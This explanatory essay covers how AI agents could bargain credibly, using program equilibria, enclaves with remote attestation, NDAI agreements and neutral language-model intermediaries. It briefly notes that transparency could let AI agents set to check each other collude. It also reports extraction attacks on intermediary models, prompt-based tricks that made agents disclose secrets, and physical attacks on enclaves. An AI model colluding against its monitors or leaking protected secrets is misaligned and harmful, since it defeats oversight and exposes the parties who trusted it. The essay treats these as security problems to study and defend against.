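In one of Tennenholtz's examples, two programmers decide whether to let the public use their disk space. Both do better if both allow it than if neither does, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, allow; otherwise, refuse." The two texts match, so both allow. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the programmer who switched gets no more than if both had refused.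 Neither has a reason to change programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for programs of this kind, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem, described earlier, extends the idea to players with private information.

The result also applies to the earlier game in which two agents each press or yield. If both yield, each gets 6, but either could get 7 by pressing instead. The mediator gave each agent 5 on average. With a shared computer, both can submit the program "yield if the other program is identical to mine; otherwise, press" and get 6 each. An agent that submits something else faces an opponent that presses, so it gets at most 2.

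Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space makes two programs different, and agents from different developers would never match. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) instead studies programs that run each other, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's more flexible program does. Simulation also works with programs that are hard to interpret.

Another type of program cooperates only if it can find a mathematical proof, within a set length, that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the allowed length is large enough, even though the task seems circular because each has to prove what the other will do before it acts. Duclaux and colleagues checked results of this kind with Lean, a proof-checking program. They say that model weights could serve as a player's program, but finding such a proof about a large language model would run into the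 same difficulty as proving other claims about all inputs.

They also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. At one extreme, the distribution identifies the opponent exactly. At the other, it is the same for every opponent, which reduces to the ordinary game. A zero-knowledge proof of one predicate would fall between these extremes, since it rules out only the programs that fail the predicate. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They worry that this may be harmful, since two agents that developers have assigned to check each other could use transparency to collude.

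A commitment provides part of what a program equilibrium needs. It fixes A's program before A sees B's, so A cannot rewrite the program in response. Proofs about the committed program can also let B learn something about how it behaves without seeing its text.

Committing to a program does not ensure that it runs. Tennenholtz's shared computer runs the files that the players submit, but an agent that publishes a digest keeps control of its own machines. His model also needs a way to ensure that the players act on the computer's output. The computer only works out what each player should do, and he points out that it need not have the authority to carry out those actions.

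Two agents could replace part of the shared computer with secure computation. Each would enter a short program that matches its earlier commitment, and the computation would run both programs and reveal only the actions they choose. Each agent would then know that the committed programs had chosen the actions, but it would still depend on the other agent to carry out its action, unless the output is itself the action, such as a signed payment order that a bank will honour.

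### What an agent is and what it will do

A can prove its strength to B, but no fact about A's present weights can settle whether A will keep a promise not to attack after B has paid. Fearon's other main cause of war, described earlier, concerns promises of this kind.

Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both know this, so neither has anything to reveal. They would both be better off leaving each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to do so. The prospect of future dealings does not deter an ambush, because the victim of a successful one cannot retaliate.

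Countries face the same problem when attacking first greatly improves the chance of winning. Suppose A and B both know that A would win 70% of fights without a surprise attack, 85% if A strikes first, and 55% if B does. Each side still loses 10 by fighting. A 70–30 split gives both sides more than the 60 and 20 they would expect from a fight without surprise. But A expects 75 from striking first, and B expects 35. No division of 100 can give A at least 75 and B at least 35, so whatever they agree, at least one side will be tempted to attack.

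B already knows A's strength, so proving it would change nothing here. A would instead have to prove an upper limit on what it could gain from a surprise attack, and A's next upgrade could make that proof irrelevant.

Societies usually make promises binding through outside enforcement. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each party is bound to honour the contract if the other is. Zhu and colleagues designed games in which the environment enforces the agreed joint plan, which makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

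AI agents can use similar arrangements when an outside party controls what they are bargaining over. A buyer can deposit the price with a bank, which pays the seller once the seller proves that it has delivered the agreed item. The bank will still pay even if the buyer's owner replaces the model or rewrites its instructions the next day. A bank cannot hold one agent's ability to attack another, so the two agents would need some other way to enforce a truce.

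## Trusted hardware and neutral AI intermediaries as substitutes

A chip that can sign a statement of what it is running can serve as a neutral intermediary between two agents. The chip's maker builds in a trusted execution environment (or enclave), a region that other software on the machine cannot read or change. The server's owner controls the operating system but sees only encrypted data entering and leaving the enclave. A user checks an enclave through remote attestation. The user sends it a fresh random number, the chip signs that number together with a hash of the program in the enclave, and the user verifies the signature with the maker's public key.

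In the dispute over a prize of 100, A turned inspectors away because they would have found its weak point as well as confirming its strength. An enclave could carry out the inspection and then forget the weak point:

1. A and B agree on a short program. It runs A's weights on B's tasks, counts the correct answers, outputs "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else.
2. They load the program into an enclave, and each checks the attestation.
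3. A encrypts its weights, and B its tasks, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program announces the result and stops.

B never sees the weights, and because A never sees the tasks, B can reuse them for the next model. Companies already follow part of this procedure. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key server that releases the key to an encrypted model only after the machine has passed attestation.

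Programs in an enclave run at close to normal speed. In Nvidia's own benchmarks, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, AI models run at up to 98% of normal speed. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite tests in which the slowdown was below 7%. A zero-knowledge proof of a run takes tens of times as long as the run itself. Running a whole model by secure computation is slower still. One system that Duddu and He cite takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

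### What both sides have to trust

Both agents have to trust the chip's maker in return for this speed. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. Anyone with a copy of the key could sign a false statement about any program, so the agents depend on the maker to guard its keys. Nvidia also runs the service that checks its chips' signed statements against a list of approved configurations.

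Attestation shows which program is running, but the agents must still check whether it does what they want. A flaw in the program could leak a secret even if the chip is sound, and Nvidia does not claim to protect against such flaws. A short program with a one-word output is far easier to check than a complete negotiation system.

Attestation also doesn't reveal where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently redirect a user's connection from a genuine machine to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

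The location matters because enclaves offer limited protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on the enclaves in current Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek reports that, according to the researchers, their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those processors. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a further attack on both companies' enclaves.

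The makers' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly worries about malicious software, but in a dispute, one of the two parties may own the machine.

The agents also can't watch the program erase their secrets. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to ensure that they retain nothing between uses, so operators have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again (*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, 2025).

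### Showing an invention without giving it away

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to solve an old problem for inventors. An investor will not pay for an invention it hasn't seen, but once it has, it can use the idea without paying. In the paper's model, the inventor knows what the invention is worth and decides how much of it to reveal. Without an enclave, the investor can take whatever the inventor reveals, so the inventor reveals nothing and earns only what it can make without the investor.

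Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it, which is what an inventor who stays silent gets. Each side sends an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent. The agents split the extra 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 and gains 30. If they don't agree, the program deletes the invention and the conversation. In general, if the inventor alone could earn a fraction *α* of the value, the price is (1 + *α*)/2 of the value. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the agents are reliable and the enclave is secure enough for an invention of that value.

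The scheme does not rely on any single enclave being secure. The parties divide the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that only several providers acting together could reconstruct it. Suppose three would have to collude and there is an even chance of detection. Each would then have a half chance of gaining a third of the secret's value and a half chance of paying a penalty, so collusion is profitable only if the secret is worth more than three times the penalty. An inventor with a more valuable secret would disclose only as much of it as is safe, and both sides would still do better than if the inventor disclosed nothing.

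The scheme also tolerates agents that make mistakes. The investor gives its agent a fixed budget, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low. If the best possible invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60%, the investor's expected profit disappears when payment errors reach 0.4 without a budget cap, or 0.6 with one.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to proving selected facts about the invention, partly because a buyer may not know what to ask. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift accepts proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, then discovers that it has bought an elephant. This problem hardly arises in the dispute over the prize, because B knows that it needs to learn A's strength, but it is more serious for a company judging an unfamiliar product. Proving a fact can also give away something valuable. During the Second World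 War, simply confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

This works only if the agents use the protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to play the inventor's agent and varied what they told the models about the enclave. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed.

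| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check had mixed effects: Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The experiment used no real enclave, and an unsupported claim alone raised the average score by half. An operator could therefore trick an agent into disclosing information by lying in its prompt. It is safer for ordinary software to check the attestation and withhold the secret until it passes, as Nvidia's key server does with model weights. This does not solve the problem of agents being too guarded. In an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park with the board game Diplomacy,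 models that could negotiate under this protection formed fewer and weaker alliances.

### Promising to forget

*Conditional Recall* studies what players could gain from being able to commit to forgetting something. It adds to ordinary game theory an imaginary pill that leaves a player unable to tell certain past events apart, and the other players can see that the player has taken it. An enclave that erases an AI agent's memory has the same effect. In one example, two countries each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither can use the visit to plan an attack.

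Forgetting a customer can also replace a promise about prices. Suppose a shop sees the same customer on two days and thinks the most the customer will pay each day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 30 on the first day, then 60 on the second day if the customer bought and 30 if not. Customers with limits between 30 and 60 wait until the second day to avoid the higher price, and the shop earns an average of 45 over the two days. If the shop forgets the customer overnight, it charges 50 on both days and earns an average of 50.

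However, the customers' average gain over the two days falls by 7.5, from 32.5 to 25, which is more than the extra 5 the shop makes. In *Conditional Recall*'s example of a buyer haggling over a carpet, only the buyer gains from forgetting, but the seller is no worse off. A buyer who cannot remember how long the seller has held out will never conclude that the seller is stubborn, so the seller gives in at once and the buyer gets its price. The seller loses nothing because, even if the buyer could remember, holding out would be worth no more to the seller on average than giving in at once. The buyer keeps everything that the two save by avoiding the delay, so an agent that offers to forget may be doing so for its own benefit.

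An enclave can make forgetting credible only for information the agent received inside it. If B learned A's weak point some other way, erasing one copy would not prove that B had forgotten it, because B could have kept another.

### A language model as the neutral party

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a language model that represents neither party, unlike the agents in an NDAI agreement, which each represent one side. The parties agree on the model, its prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. They then give the model their secrets, and it returns one of the permitted outputs. The model must keep no memory of the exchange and have no other way to send information out. The parties could run it in an enclave or ask an organisation they both trust to host it.

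For the millionaires' problem, the prompt would ask which of two numbers is larger, and the model could answer only "first" or "second". There is little point in this, since a garbled circuit can compare two small numbers with about 2 kB of data. The proposal is more useful when nobody can write the question as an exact function. For example, two research groups might want to know whether they are working on the same problem, and a model can read both groups' project lists and answer yes or no.

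A neutral AI intermediary gives much weaker guarantees than cryptography. Shumailov and colleagues accept that these guarantees can never be fully proved, because a question in ordinary language may not have one exact meaning. They also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether three-colourings were valid, the problem used earlier to explain zero-knowledge proofs. It was right only 35% of the time on a thousand random graphs and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. It more often succeeded in writing a correct program to check the colouring, so a model could leave the exact parts of a question to ordinary code. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now more than two years old, and newer models would probably do much better at checking colourings directly.

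Manipulation is a harder problem. If the neutral model is public, A can test different accounts of the dispute on its own copy until it finds one that produces a ruling in A's favor. If the model is secret, neither party can check that it is neutral.

Duddu and He built a system of this kind and tested it with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights in an enclave on an H100. In one test, the models had to answer questions about a private document without revealing details its owner wanted to protect. Questions designed to extract those details always succeeded with two of the models and succeeded 57% of the time with the third. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check every reply and rewrite it if necessary. After that, about 1% of replies quoted a protected detail and at most 3% revealed one in any form. Answers to ordinary questions were almost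 as accurate as before.

These checks increased the time per answer from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 if the reply needed rewriting. The 3% may be too low, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, both to check the replies and to judge whether they leaked, and it could easily miss the same leak twice. A neutral model that can answer only yes or no can leak far less.

### Comparing the four approaches

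| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure computation | Trusted hardware | Neutral AI intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what one must trust | Cryptographic assumptions and one's own checking software | Cryptographic assumptions and one's own software | The chip maker, its keys, the program and whoever has physical access | The model's judgement and its host, or the hardware it runs on |
| Cost | Tens of times the cost of running the model | Tiny for comparing two numbers; minutes per token for a language model | A few per cent more than running the model | One model run, plus any checks on the output |
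| Model size handled | About 32 billion weights, or 400 billion if the model uses few of them at a time | About 7 billion weights, very slowly | Models that fit on up to eight linked chips | The same as the hardware; tested with 7 to 9 billion weights |
| Kinds of fact handled | Exact statements about one party's committed data | Exact functions of both parties' secrets | Anything a program can compute from both parties' secrets | Questions in ordinary language that nobody can define exactly |
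| What happens if trust fails | A false statement may pass, or the proofs may leak the secret | The other party may learn the secret or falsify the result | An attacker may read every secret and forge the result, perhaps unnoticed | The model may give a wrong or manipulated answer, or leak a secret |

Zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation, trusted hardware and neutral AI intermediaries don't make a party enter its true price limit. But an enclave can test model A's weights directly, so if A is weak, it cannot pass by claiming to be strong.

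### Hostile agents and commercial partners

Suppose A and B are hostile to each other and use chips from rival suppliers. A will not load its weights into a chip from B's supplier, because that supplier might help B read them. B will not trust an attestation from A's supplier, which might sign whatever A wants. Running the test on both suppliers' chips and requiring the results to match would make a false result harder to produce, but it would expose A's weights to both suppliers.

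Splitting the weights between the two chips, as Stephenson and colleagues suggest for secrets, protects them in storage. To run the model, however, the parties would have to either reassemble the weights in one place or compute on the separate pieces, which is slow because it requires secure computation.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. A makes the proof on its own chips and B checks it on its own, so neither needs to trust the other's supplier. A and B can compare price limits by secure computation in the same way. Both methods work only for exactly defined questions, and proofs about long tasks take a lot of computation, but a compromised chip on one side cannot make a false proof pass on the other.

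The *AViD Workshop 2026* report describes a similar trade-off. Enclaves already work on some AI chips, but they require trust in the manufacturer and usually give little protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs has been the computation they need. According to the report, attestation from inside an adversary's data centre is unlikely to be enough by itself if the adversary has a state's resources. Workshop participants discussed measuring the data centre's power use from outside, and using sealed enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal based partly on cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased its memory.

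Commercial partners can usually accept trusted hardware because they can sue if something goes wrong, and they often share a cloud provider that has little reason to attack its own machines for one customer's benefit. An enclave lets them test a large model at nearly full speed, and a neutral model inside it can answer questions that no proof could cover. As a rough limit, based on the calculation by Stephenson and colleagues, the secret should be worth less than what the people able to steal it would risk losing.

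The choice of protection also depends on how long the secret stays valuable. A leaked price limit has little use after the deal, while leaked weights can help a competitor for years. A buyer might therefore put its price limit into an enclave on a shared cloud but keep its weights on its own machines, and use a zero-knowledge proof to show the seller the one fact it needs about them.
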